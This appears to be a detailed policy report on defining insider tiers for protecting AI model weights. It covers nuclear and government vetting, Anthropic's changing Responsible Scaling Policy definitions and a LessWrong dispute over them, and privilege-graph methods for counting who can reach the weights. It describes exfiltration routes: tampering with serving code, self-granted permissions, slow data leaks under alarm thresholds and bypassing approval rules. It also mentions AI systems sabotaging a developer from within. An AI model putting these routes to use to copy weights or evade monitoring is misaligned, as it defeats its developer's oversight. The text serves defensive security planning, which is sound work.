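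Everyone in the program needs a Q clearance and must renew their certification at least every 12 months. Renewal involves a supervisor's review, a medical assessment that includes an interview with a psychologist, a management evaluation and a review of the person's security file. Staff take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some undergo a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph. All staff must report worrying behavior in themselves and in certified colleagues. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately remove them from these duties and bar them from the areas that hold the material, even under escort.

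These rules applied as of July 2026, but they could later expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May, would have made the program's regulation expire after five years unless the department extended it. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending.

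Much of the rest of government now also keeps checking people after hiring, though less intensively. Investigators used to re-examine people every few years and could miss an arrest or a large debt in between. At the end of June 2026, the main investigating agency replaced these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, with continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff to changes. In August, the regulation on sensitive posts still contained a five-year reinvestigation requirement for holders without classified access. The *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) from OPM, the government's personnel office, extends continuous vetting to low-risk and public trust posts. OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) explains that amended rules, which took effect on July 30, also let the office act against employees for conduct after their appointment.

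### Privileged users in computer security

Computer security also sorts insiders by access. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a NIST catalog of safeguards, includes specific controls for privileged users. These users are trusted with security functions that ordinary users can't perform, such as creating accounts or changing permissions. The controls include restricting privileged accounts to particular people or roles, logging what those people do with them, and making administrators use an ordinary account for ordinary work, so that an attacker who takes over their email doesn't automatically control the system.

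Privileged status alone would be a poor criterion for the top tier, as the bank cases suggested, because it measures a person's power over a system and is a weak guide to the value of what the system holds. A researcher who can read the weights file counts as an ordinary user, while someone who administers the cafeteria's payment system counts as a privileged one.

The catalog's principle of least privilege is more useful here. It allows each user only the access their assigned tasks require, and it also applies to programs acting on a user's behalf, which would include AI agents. Organizations are supposed to review privileges periodically and remove those that people no longer need. SP 800-53 also connects access to vetting by calling for a risk designation for every position and screening before anyone gets access.

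### Motive

Access tiers show how much harm a person could do, but not how likely that person is to do it. Two administrators with identical permissions belong in the same tier even if one is content and the other is deep in debt and angry about a missed promotion. The systems described above therefore vet people more closely the more harm they could do.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this makes sense. Suppose each of two employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting a theft, and that any attempt succeeds. One could take weights worth $1 billion and the other a document worth $1 million, so the expected losses are $100,000 and $100 a year. A check that halves the chance of an attempt would save $50,000 a year in the first case and $50 in the second. If the check costs $5,000, the company should run it only on the first employee.

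The calculation probably understates the difference, since recruiters also seek out people with access. The IAEA recommends grading checks by access and authority, so that network administrators are checked more often and more thoroughly than human resources staff. It lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as possible motives. Checks therefore cover problems such as debts, grievances and addictions, all of which can develop after someone joins.

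Coercion is the hardest of these to screen for. A check can find a gambling debt that a blackmailer might exploit, but a threat against an employee's child works even on someone with a spotless record. The IAEA suggests encouraging staff to report intimidation. Requiring two people's approval also helps, because a coercer then has to control both people, or control one and deceive the other. Limits on access are therefore necessary even if vetting works well, and they also protect employees by giving coercers less reason to threaten them.

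### Does vetting work?

The available evidence shows that vetting finds relevant facts about people, but gives little indication of how much harm it prevents. The Performance Accountability Council reports that continuous vetting still finds actionable information that neither the employee nor anyone else had reported. In a survey by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, agencies named access to real-time information about staff as the main benefit of the reforms as of September 2024. But learning about an arrest sooner does not necessarily prevent espionage, and nobody can observe what people who fail a check would have done with the access they were denied.

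Vetting has also failed in well-known cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991.

Vetting is hard partly because few employees would steal the weights. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, two of whom would steal them if they could, and its check flags 80 percent of such people and 5 percent of everyone else. (These numbers are also invented, and most real checks are probably less accurate.) The company would flag about 50 innocent employees along with one or two would-be thieves. If it used access tiers to limit the check to the 50 people with a path to the weights, the check would be no more accurate, but the company could expect only two or three false alarms, few enough to investigate carefully.

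False alarms aside, each alert takes work to resolve. In the quarter ending June 2026, the number of pending federal investigations following up on continuous vetting alerts rose from 9,000 to 27,000. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because of delays in improving continuous vetting. Only 54 percent of staff in nonsensitive public trust posts were enrolled in continuous vetting. At seven agencies that GAO examined in 2024, just 14 percent of the data on continuous vetting was accurate and complete, which makes it hard for the government to learn whether the system works.

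Reports from colleagues may be as useful as automated checks, since other people knew something about the plan in most of the bank incidents. This supports the Human Reliability Program's duty to report, although insiders who were caught are more likely to have confided in someone than those who weren't.

### What an AI company could borrow

An AI developer could adopt several of these practices without any new legal power. It could rate each job by the damage its holder could do alone and undetected, reduce that damage where possible, and reserve its closest checks for the jobs that remain dangerous. It could also copy how the Human Reliability Program treats temporary removal from the program, as a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay. This probably makes supervisors more willing to act and colleagues more willing to report concerns.

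AI developers would find the vetting harder to copy. Staff in the Human Reliability Program sign waivers that allow medical examinations and the sharing of the results, and officials resolve any doubt about certification against the employee. Government investigators can search official records that private employers can't. US law bars most private employers from requiring polygraph tests and restricts the medical questions they may ask, and the IAEA notes that other countries' laws may limit checks too. A developer would therefore know less about the people in its top tier than the government knows about its own staff, and should rely more on limiting their access.

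Staff turnover also makes vetting harder. Initial high-risk investigations took the main federal agency an average of 82 days in the quarter ending June 2026, against a goal of 45. For an engineer who stays two years, 82 days is about 11 percent of the job. The government lets about 80 percent of workers start before a final decision, according to incomplete data from the Performance Accountability Council, but agencies may not waive the investigation before appointing someone to a special-sensitive post. A developer could similarly let new engineers begin on less sensitive work and withhold access to the weights until their checks finish. Engineers also change projects often, so a tier assigned at hiring could be wrong within weeks. Checks on debts or grievances don't apply to an AI agent, whose developer can limit its permissions but must assess its behavior in other ways.

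Nuclear security also depends on physical facts that don't hold for software. A careful inventory may reveal that plutonium is missing from a vault, and the authorities can try to recover it. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and investigators who found one copy couldn't be sure it was the only one. The developer therefore has to watch who reads the file and what leaves the network. Slow theft is a danger at AI developers as well as nuclear plants. If the weights fill two terabytes and an alarm sounds only when someone sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, an insider could send out the whole file in 200 days without setting it off.

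## What happened when Anthropic defined insiders by access?

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, sorted its insiders into two tiers by what they could access. It then excluded the upper tier from a security standard it was about to apply for the first time. The definition lasted nine months before Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and during that time an outside critic and an Anthropic employee disagreed about whom it covered.

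The definition was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has set out since September 2023 what safeguards dangerous models need. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard applied to any model that could either significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

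### From skill to access

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined "most attackers" as hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programs that used broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic promised controls against most insider risk and made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That exception depended on an insider's ability and backers, neither of which a company can look up in its own records.

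Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, replaced this footnote. It defined basic insider risk as risk from an insider without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", and sophisticated insider risk as risk from one who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to those systems. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insider risk and put sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope.

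This change made fairly little difference for insiders working for a foreign state, because version 2.1 already excluded states that targeted Anthropic by compromising its insiders. It mattered more for employees acting for themselves. An engineer with access to the weights who wanted to sell them would presumably have counted as part of "most insider risk" in April 2025, but was out of scope by June.

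Anthropic used "sophisticated", a word that ordinarily describes skill, to name a tier defined by access. An office manager who could request an hour on a server running Claude would have been a sophisticated insider, while a former intelligence-service hacker with no such access would have been a basic one.

The name "sophisticated insiders" mattered because many readers would see it without the definition. In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a "minor revision" that excludes sophisticated insiders, without defining the term there. Someone who read only that entry would probably picture a few highly trained spies, not everyone who could ask for access to a server.

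The two tiers also overlapped. An employee who could request temporary access but had not yet done so was basic for lacking access and sophisticated for being able to request it. Anthropic presumably meant to put such employees in the upper tier, and there may have been many of them. In October 2024 the company had announced plans to replace standing high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which would require a justification and another employee's approval. At a company that has done this, nearly everyone in the upper tier is there because they can request access, so the tier's size depends on who is allowed to submit a request. That could be a handful of people or the entire engineering staff.

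### Why Anthropic excluded the upper tier

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of dangerous model. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats safeguards, was more likely than theft to cause this, so the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not affect the risk much. For models that could automate research, it worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

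The argument about weapons is reasonable up to a point, but the harm depends on how many people get a copy of the weights, not on how many steal them. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not withdraw it the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument must therefore also assume that employees with access would very rarely steal the weights, or would keep them private if they did. That may well be true, since a thief who wants to sell the weights has a reason not to publish them.

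The argument about automated research seems weaker. A competitor or a foreign government could use a stolen copy of such a model to speed up its own research, without any of Anthropic's safeguards. And the danger Anthropic did name, sabotage by AI systems with access to its internal systems, is also an insider threat if an AI system can be an insider.

The exclusion was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the list. Organized cybercrime groups remained in scope, even though a gang that takes over an engineer's account has the same access as the engineer. One participant in the later dispute doubted for this reason that Anthropic could be highly protected against cybercriminals if the exception covered a large fraction of its technical staff.

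The ASL-3 standard still called for minimizing and monitoring access to the weights, which would hinder a thief with access as well as one without. But Anthropic no longer had to show that its defenses would work against the people best placed to steal the weights. It first applied the standard eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4. Some critics suspected that the company could not have met the earlier wording. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but also with Anthropic checking its promises carefully before they took effect.

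### The dispute on LessWrong

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka published the closest public examination of the definition on LessWrong, an online forum he runs where many people who work on AI safety write. He had raised the matter privately with Anthropic a month or two earlier. His post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), began from the fact that Anthropic had included corporate espionage teams among the attackers it promised to resist.

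Anthropic runs Claude in data centers that belong to Amazon and Google, and on the day of the post it announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered its own espionage team to steal the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the entry logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. A competent team could then probably extract the weights from a machine's memory. Habryka cited Anthropic's own paper on protecting models from this kind of attack. Most of the paper's recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centers. If this was right, Anthropic was not protected against three of the espionage teams with the most to gain, and was probably violating its own policy.

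Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models and had made no exceptions for cloud providers. Clinton would not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton added in a later email that the May exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern.

Those are two different defenses. Anthropic doesn't need the exclusion if its protections hold against a cloud provider's own staff. If the exclusion covers those staff, Anthropic could meet its standard even if they could steal the weights.

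Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, relied on the exclusion. He thought "insider" could naturally include people at partner companies, and cited CISA's definition, which covers vendors and contractors. He argued that people with authorized access pose similar problems wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. At this level of AI capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists, and he didn't think theft by a cloud provider would add much to the risk from them.

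Habryka reported asking between five and 15 people, many with some background in security, and said none of them read "insiders" that way. They took it to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. Another participant searched RAND's 2024 report and found that it mentions only employees almost everywhere it discusses insider threats, although one passage gives company employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are other kinds.

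Habryka has the better reading of the text on this point. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' environments in a separate requirement. CISA's definition shows that the broader usage exists, but a company that wants to exclude thousands of people at other firms from a security promise should give readers that definition.

They also disagreed about whether such a theft was likely. Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve it. Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three had a capable team at about 50 percent, and the chance that any would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 percent. In a related exchange on Twitter, the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka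 responded with a hypothetical in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude raised the chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of getting caught was under 10 percent. The theft would then be worth about 3 percent of the company's value, so it would pay off financially unless getting caught cost the company more than about 30 percent of its value. Hodak replied that this was not an ordinary business calculation, because the theft would almost certainly be a felony and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka answered that executives under enough pressure do sometimes commit felonies, citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

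Habryka was guessing at the numbers and agreed that the theft was unlikely. But Anthropic had promised protection against whole classes of attacker, not only those with a strong motive, so whether it kept that promise depends on what those attackers could do.

### "Access to systems" or "access to weights"

The number of people Anthropic had excluded also depended on the reading. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's version of the upper tier included 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the people Habryka had consulted expected 50 to 100. Both figures came from Habryka, and Anthropic published no count of its own. Karnofsky disputed the larger one, saying that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber outsiders in the tier and that thousands of people at partner companies did not have authorized access to the weights.

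Habryka pointed out that the footnote referred to access to "systems that process model weights", not authorized access to the weights themselves. A data center's managers have physical access to those systems, because they can more or less walk up to the machines. Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had associated the upper tier with authorized access to the weights. He had asked colleagues why Anthropic had worded it differently, but still did not know.

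The two phrases produce very different tiers. The entries below assume that "insider" includes partners' staff.

| Person | Access to systems that process weights | Authorized access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with approval to copy the weights file | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher who runs Claude through an internal tool that hides the file | Yes, if using the system counts | No |
| Administrator who can change other people's permissions | Depends on which systems they manage | No, though they might be able to grant it to themselves |
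| Technician who replaces parts in a cloud provider's servers | Yes, physically | No |
| Executive who can give that technician orders | Only through the technician | No |
| Customer who asks Claude a question | Yes, taken literally | No |

The footnote did not specify what kind of "access" made someone a sophisticated insider. Access can mean sending a question to a machine, logging in to it, touching it, reading a file on it or taking that file away. "Systems that process model weights" is also vague, since it could mean a few storage servers or every machine that runs Claude. If both terms are read broadly, Anthropic's customers would count as sophisticated insiders, which nobody at the company intended.

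"Authorized access to weights" is tidier, but it covers only granted access, so it leaves out the administrator and the technician, who might be able to get the file without anyone's permission. A more useful definition would name the harmful act, such as copying the weights to a machine that Anthropic doesn't control, and include everyone who could do it alone. An access tier is clear only if it specifies both the act and its target, and Anthropic had left both open.

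Karnofsky's clarification also weakened the defense based on the exclusion. If the upper tier contained only people with authorized access, it left out a cloud provider's technicians, so Anthropic had promised to withstand them. Karnofsky accepted this. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against the technicians, but Karnofsky said the decision belonged to others and acknowledged not knowing every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought Anthropic was probably not that well protected. Another commenter described cloud hardware built to shut out even the provider's own operators, but Habryka doubted it would hold against someone with unlimited time at the machine.

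The two ended their exchange there. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because it depended on security arrangements that Anthropic had good reason to keep private, so Habryka's charge of a breach remains unproven. The criticism of the wording is much better supported, because an Anthropic employee defending the policy had misread its central phrase. Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer version. Habryka had suggested an explicit exception for the big cloud providers, a word other than "insider" for the excluded group, or at least a definition of "insider" in the policy.

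None of these would have changed whom Anthropic chose to defend against. Anthropic used its access tiers to decide whom it could leave out, while nuclear plants and government agencies use theirs to decide who needs the strongest precautions. Leaving people out was a decision about scope, not a fault in the method, but access tiers make that decision easy because the people with the most access are also the most expensive to defend against.

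The new exclusion had one advantage over the old one, which was that Anthropic could have counted the people in its upper tier, whereas nobody can count a company's "highly sophisticated" insiders. If Anthropic had published that number, readers could have judged how much the exclusion mattered.

### Version 3 and the most privileged insiders

Anthropic rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026, and removed the two tiers. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new one separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

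Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, deals with insiders mainly under automated research. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees and other insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules on how staff may use the models, along with strong compartmentalization, controls or monitoring to prevent anyone from getting around those rules. The policy explicitly applies this to employees and contractors up to the CEO and the most privileged technical staff.

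This reverses the approach of May 2025, when the standard excluded the people with the most access. The recommendation is now that a developer should test its defenses against those people. It also avoids some of the earlier trouble because it covers everyone up to the maximum level of access, so it doesn't need a line between two tiers. It extends beyond theft, so a developer would also have to consider internal tools with fewer restrictions than its public products, and the possibility that someone modifies a model without permission. It is still unclear whether "other insiders" includes a cloud provider's staff.

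Under its own, different plan for the same threshold, Anthropic intends to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, a term that here covers "humans as well as AI systems themselves". It also plans ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and regular reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

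Logs may deter employees who fear getting caught, and they could reveal preparations in time to stop a theft. They don't by themselves prevent someone with maximal access from copying a file. Whoever runs the logging system will also have some of the broadest access in the company. The plan could contribute to the strong argument that Anthropic recommends, but it would not be enough on its own.

Version 3.4 does turn the recommendations into commitments in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, and would delay development if necessary. In the second, there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and Anthropic promises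 to match or exceed their precautions. Neither case is likely while several companies have similarly capable models and some of them publish little about their security.

The 2025 exclusion may still apply to less dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendation on theft mentions only precautions against opportunistic thieves, a description that hardly fits an engineer who already has access to the weights.

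### The threshold Anthropic now says it has met

The recommendation on insiders became more urgent in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a US company files before such a sale. On November 2, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for automated research. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met.

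A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic relied on the second test, basing its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

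By Anthropic's own account, AI development has reached the point at which a developer should be able to contain its most privileged insiders, including its CEO. That does not oblige Anthropic to contain them. The company writes that it cannot commit unilaterally to the industry-wide recommendations, and in the filing it said only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Even the conditional commitments may not apply, because they depend on Anthropic having such a model or being about to have one, and Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models or include a date for their arrival.

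Version 3.4 still appeared to be the current policy on November 12. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination, and the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was an August risk report. Anthropic has tightened internal access in at least one small way. Since July, it has had to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance, partly because the company is growing.

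### Other developers

Other large developers have been less specific about insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's security levels and so adopts RAND's treatment of insiders, which excludes them from the threat model at SL2 and includes them from SL3. Meta's 2025 framework proposed restricting its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. That limits how many people could steal a model, but Meta made no commitment about what would happen if one of them tried. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for general security controls, including access restrictions, but did not divide insiders into tiers. Anthropic's footnote drew more criticism than any of these, at least partly because it was precise enough for people outside the company to test.

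## How would an AI developer work out who can reach what?

To avoid a dispute like the one over Anthropic's footnote, a developer has to define access before it counts who has it. It then has to trace every route by which people could reach the model weights, including unintended ones. Network security researchers have traced such routes since the 1990s, so a developer could borrow much of their method.

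### Using, reading, copying, changing and granting

"Access to a model" can mean at least five abilities. Using a model means sending it prompts and receiving answers. Reading its weights means seeing the numbers that make up the model, as a researcher might to study how it works internally. Copying the weights means transferring them to a machine the developer doesn't control. Changing them includes further training, which could remove the model's safeguards or add hidden behavior. Granting access means giving someone, possibly oneself, any of the other four abilities.

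Someone with one kind of access can often get another. Anyone who can run their own program to read the weights can usually also copy them elsewhere, unless something limits what leaves the network. RAND's SL3 therefore calls for software that gives authorized staff only simple forms of access to the weights and makes copying harder. The ability to grant access is probably the easiest to overlook, because an administrator without permission to open the weights may still be able to create that permission in a minute.

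The weights are also probably stored in more than one place. RAND lists five environments where a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the service it offers customers, and installations that another organization runs. Each may have its own copy, and RAND includes less secure extra copies among its 38 attack vectors. A list of people who can open the main file would omit an engineer who can open only a forgotten research copy.

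### What the records say and what the system allows

Granted access is what a company's records say a person may use, while effective reach is everything that person could get to alone. Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008), in *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, explain how the two differ by distinguishing four levels of access policy. An ideal policy would take account of who is acting and why. It might let someone read medical records to treat patients but not to sell the information to insurers. A computer can't check a person's purpose or tell whether the right person typed the password, so any policy it can enforce is looser than the ideal. The policy that administrators set up may be looser still, for example if they forget to close a former employee's account. The last level is whatever the system in fact allows, including anything that a software flaw makes possible.

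Granted access corresponds roughly to the policy administrators set up, and effective reach to what the system allows. Bishop and colleagues locate insider threats in the gaps between levels like these. They also argue that how much of an insider someone is depends on the resource. If a company is worried about printed documents leaving the building, a janitor is an insider and employees who work from home are not. For a database, the remote employees could be more like insiders than the janitor.

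This means the developer can't rank everyone in a single order without first ranking the resources. *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* proposes ranking resources by their value to the business and then identifying who can reach the most valuable, which produces a ranked list of the people who could do the most damage. Business value is too narrow a measure for an AI developer, since much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people outside the company, but the method still works if the developer ranks harms instead. The developer would then assign each person to a tier based on the worst harm they could do with any asset they can reach. Using the worst harm rather than an average keeps many harmless permissions from hiding a dangerous one.

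### Tracing routes on a graph

Lists of permissions are a poor guide to who can actually reach the weights, because a route to them can have several steps. For example, an engineer might not have permission to open the weights file but be able to change the software that runs the model for customers. That software has to load the weights, so the engineer could add a few lines of code that send them elsewhere.

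A developer can find such routes by drawing a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche use a version called a privilege graph in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. Each point is a set of privileges, such as those of one user. An arrow from X to Y means that someone with X's privileges has a method of gaining Y's. Some methods exploit flaws, such as a password that is easy to guess, but others use features that work as intended. On the Unix systems they studied, a user could let a trusted colleague use most of their privileges without a password. If that colleague extended the same trust to a third person, the third person could also reach the first user's privileges, even if the first user would not have agreed. The graph also has an arrow from X to Y whenever Y runs a program that X owns, which is essentially the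 engineer's route to the weights.

The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) identifies privilege graphs as the oldest known kind of attack graph and describes an early use at a rural bank with 30 employees. Today they are probably most often used for Microsoft's Active Directory, which many large companies use to manage accounts and permissions on Windows networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) lists rights that the arrows in such a graph can represent, such as the right to reset someone's password, add members to a group or administer a computer.

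Microsoft recommends sorting the accounts and machines on these networks into tiers. Tier 0 contains those with full control of the directory, Tier 1 the servers and important business applications, and Tier 2 ordinary users and their computers. A higher tier may control a lower one but never the reverse. Tier 0 administrators must not log in to lower-tier machines, because a login can leave credentials in a machine's memory, where an attacker could collect them. These rules are based on the "clean source principle", which requires anything an asset depends on to be as trustworthy as the asset itself. If an AI developer applied this principle to model weights, everyone who could change the access list or the software that loads the weights would belong in the same tier as the people allowed to open the file.

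In practice, networks drift from such designs as administrators grant too much access or log in to the wrong machine. Ngo cites a survey of company networks in which about 70 percent of users had at least one path to Tier 0. AI developers may run their models on quite different systems, so the figure is weak evidence of how exposed they are. But it suggests that users can reach far more than anyone meant to let them, even where the software's maker recommends explicit tiers.

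To draw its own graph, a developer would start from the weights and work backward. It would list every copy, then every account, program and machine that can read or change a copy, then anything that can control those, and so on until it reached people. The information it needs is spread across the staff account system, the code approval rules, the cloud provider's permissions and the door access records. Ngo reports that real Active Directory graphs commonly have hundreds of thousands of points and millions of arrows, so software has to do the tracing. It has to repeat the tracing often, because a login or a change of role can add a route.

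The result will show the minimum that each person can reach, because a graph contains only the weaknesses that the company knows about. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that attackers have access or capabilities nobody expected. The graph also leaves out what people know.

### Effort brings skill back

With unlimited effort, an employee could reach almost anything, so the graph needs a cutoff. Ortalo and colleagues weight each arrow by the effort its step requires. Effort combines the available tools, time, computing power and competence. In their model, the chance of completing a step with effort e is P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe), where λ is the success rate for that step. The average effort for a step is 1/λ, and the average effort for a single route is the sum of the averages for its steps.

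AI can move an employee into a higher tier without any change in permissions. Suppose a company counts an asset as within reach if one employee would have at least an even chance of getting to it in ten working days. A researcher's only route to the weights is a flaw in an internal system that takes 20 days to exploit on average. The chance of success in ten days is 1 − exp(−10/20), or about 39 percent, so the weights are out of reach. If AI cuts the average to four days, the chance rises to about 92 percent, and the researcher moves into the top tier.

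Extra routes have a similar effect. If the researcher has two separate one-step routes that each take 20 days on average, the success rates add together, so the average effort to get through by one or the other falls to ten days. The chance of success within ten days is then about 63 percent. A company that checked each route separately would wrongly conclude that the weights were out of reach.

A step that takes an expert a day might take a novice a month, so a company that estimated effort from each employee's own abilities would be sorting people by skill, which the scheme is meant to avoid. It therefore has to assume that everyone has expert help and estimate the effort for someone using the strongest model they can get. At an AI developer, this might be an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues,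 2026) counts the help that internal models provide as part of an insider's means. It also warns that safety arguments based on a lack of means are the most likely to weaken over time. A developer should redo its estimates whenever its staff get a substantially better model.

A tool has replaced this kind of skill before. According to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022), attackers used to rely on experience and rules of thumb to look for a route to a Windows network's main administrator account, until a program called BloodHound began to map the routes for them. Ortalo and colleagues had rejected the assumption that attackers take the shortest route, because an attacker would need to know the whole graph in advance. That objection applies less to someone with a mapping tool, or an AI agent that can read the company's code and documentation.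 Even without such help, insiders need little or no time for reconnaissance, as *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment* points out, so estimates of effort based on outside attackers would be too high for staff.

Any estimate will be rough. Ortalo and colleagues monitored a large real system for more than a year but did not expect to check their numbers directly against real attacks, because real attacks are too rare. A developer could instead hire testers, give them an ordinary employee's account and the company's best internal model, and see how far they get in ten days. RAND's SL3 already includes tests of insider threats by an elite outside team. Such a test can reveal a route but can't rule one out, since a different team, or the same team with more time, might find one.

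If a developer assumes that every employee has expert help, most of the company might fall in the top tier. If 70 percent of staff had a usable route to the weights, the tiers would be nearly useless for deciding whom to vet, and the company would need to fix its network first.

### An example with 277 people

All the numbers here are invented, and nobody belongs to more than one group.

| Group | People | Route to the weights |
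|---|---|---|
| Staff with standing access | 12 | Open the file |
| Staff who can request access | 60 | Ask for temporary permission, which the system grants automatically |
| Staff who administer permissions | 25 | Give themselves permission |
| Staff who can change code on the servers that run the model | 150 | Make the code send the weights elsewhere |
| The cloud provider's staff | 30 | Touch the machines |

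The top tier contains 12 people if it means those with standing access, 72 if it also includes those who can request access, and all 277 if it means everyone who could copy the weights on their own. The company could truthfully announce that only 12 people have standing access to its weights, but most readers would wrongly conclude that only those 12 could copy them.

Now suppose the company requires a second person to approve every change to code or permissions. The 150 engineers and 25 administrators can no longer act alone, so the top tier falls from 277 to 102, although nobody has lost a permission. Ngo describes the related problem of finding a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of arrows whose removal separates ordinary accounts from a valuable target. In a real company, some arrows have to stay because people need them for their work, so an administrator must review each proposed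 cut. When the company can't delete an arrow, it can often require a second approval instead.

The figure of 102 is right only if nobody can bypass the rule. If three of the 25 administrators can turn the rule off alone, they stay in the top tier and the total is 105. An emergency procedure that skips the approval would also return everyone who can use it to the top tier. If approvers accept changes without reading them, the true figure is still close to 277.

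Whether the 30 cloud staff belong in the count depends on how well the hardware protects weights in a machine's memory, which Habryka and Anthropic's defenders could not settle. If the protection worked, the top tier would fall to the 72 people who have standing access or can request it. The company's records would then accurately show who could take the weights. That seems a reasonable target for a developer, since it could then control who is in the top tier by changing who is on a list. If a colleague also had to examine each request for access, only the 12 people with standing access would remain.

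### Four tiers

For the lower tiers, suppose the company has another 400 researchers who can use unreleased models without the usual safeguards and read much of its research code, but cannot reach the weights within the effort limit. It also has 500 other staff, such as recruiters and accountants, with ordinary accounts and building passes. The tiers here have letters to avoid confusion with Microsoft's numbered tiers.

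| Tier | Worst harm within reach | People before the approval rule | People after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Copying the weights, or secretly changing them, alone | 277 | 102 |
| B | The same harm, but only with one other person's approval | 0 | 175 |
| C | Misusing a model without safeguards, or taking important research | 400 | 400 |
| D | Limited harm, such as leaking calendars or business documents | 500 | 500 |

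Tier A includes secret changes as well as theft because a developer may be unable to undo either. Delaney and colleagues point out that corrupting the data or code used to train later models could cause damage that compounds and is hard to detect. In the example, the same people can do both, but in a real company someone might be able to corrupt a training run without being able to copy the resulting model. That person would still belong in Tier A.

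The people in Tier B also need watching, since two of them could conspire or one could deceive the other. They are in a separate tier from Tier C because an outsider who recruited one of them would need only one more person, or a careless approver, to get the weights.

People in the same tier can still differ enough to warrant different monitoring. One of the 12 could start copying the file at once, whereas a cloud technician might need special equipment and several hours beside the machine. The tier boundaries also depend on how the company ranks harms. If it thought its research methods were worth as much to a rival as its weights, it would have to move many of the 400 researchers to a higher tier.

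### Grading access for outside evaluators

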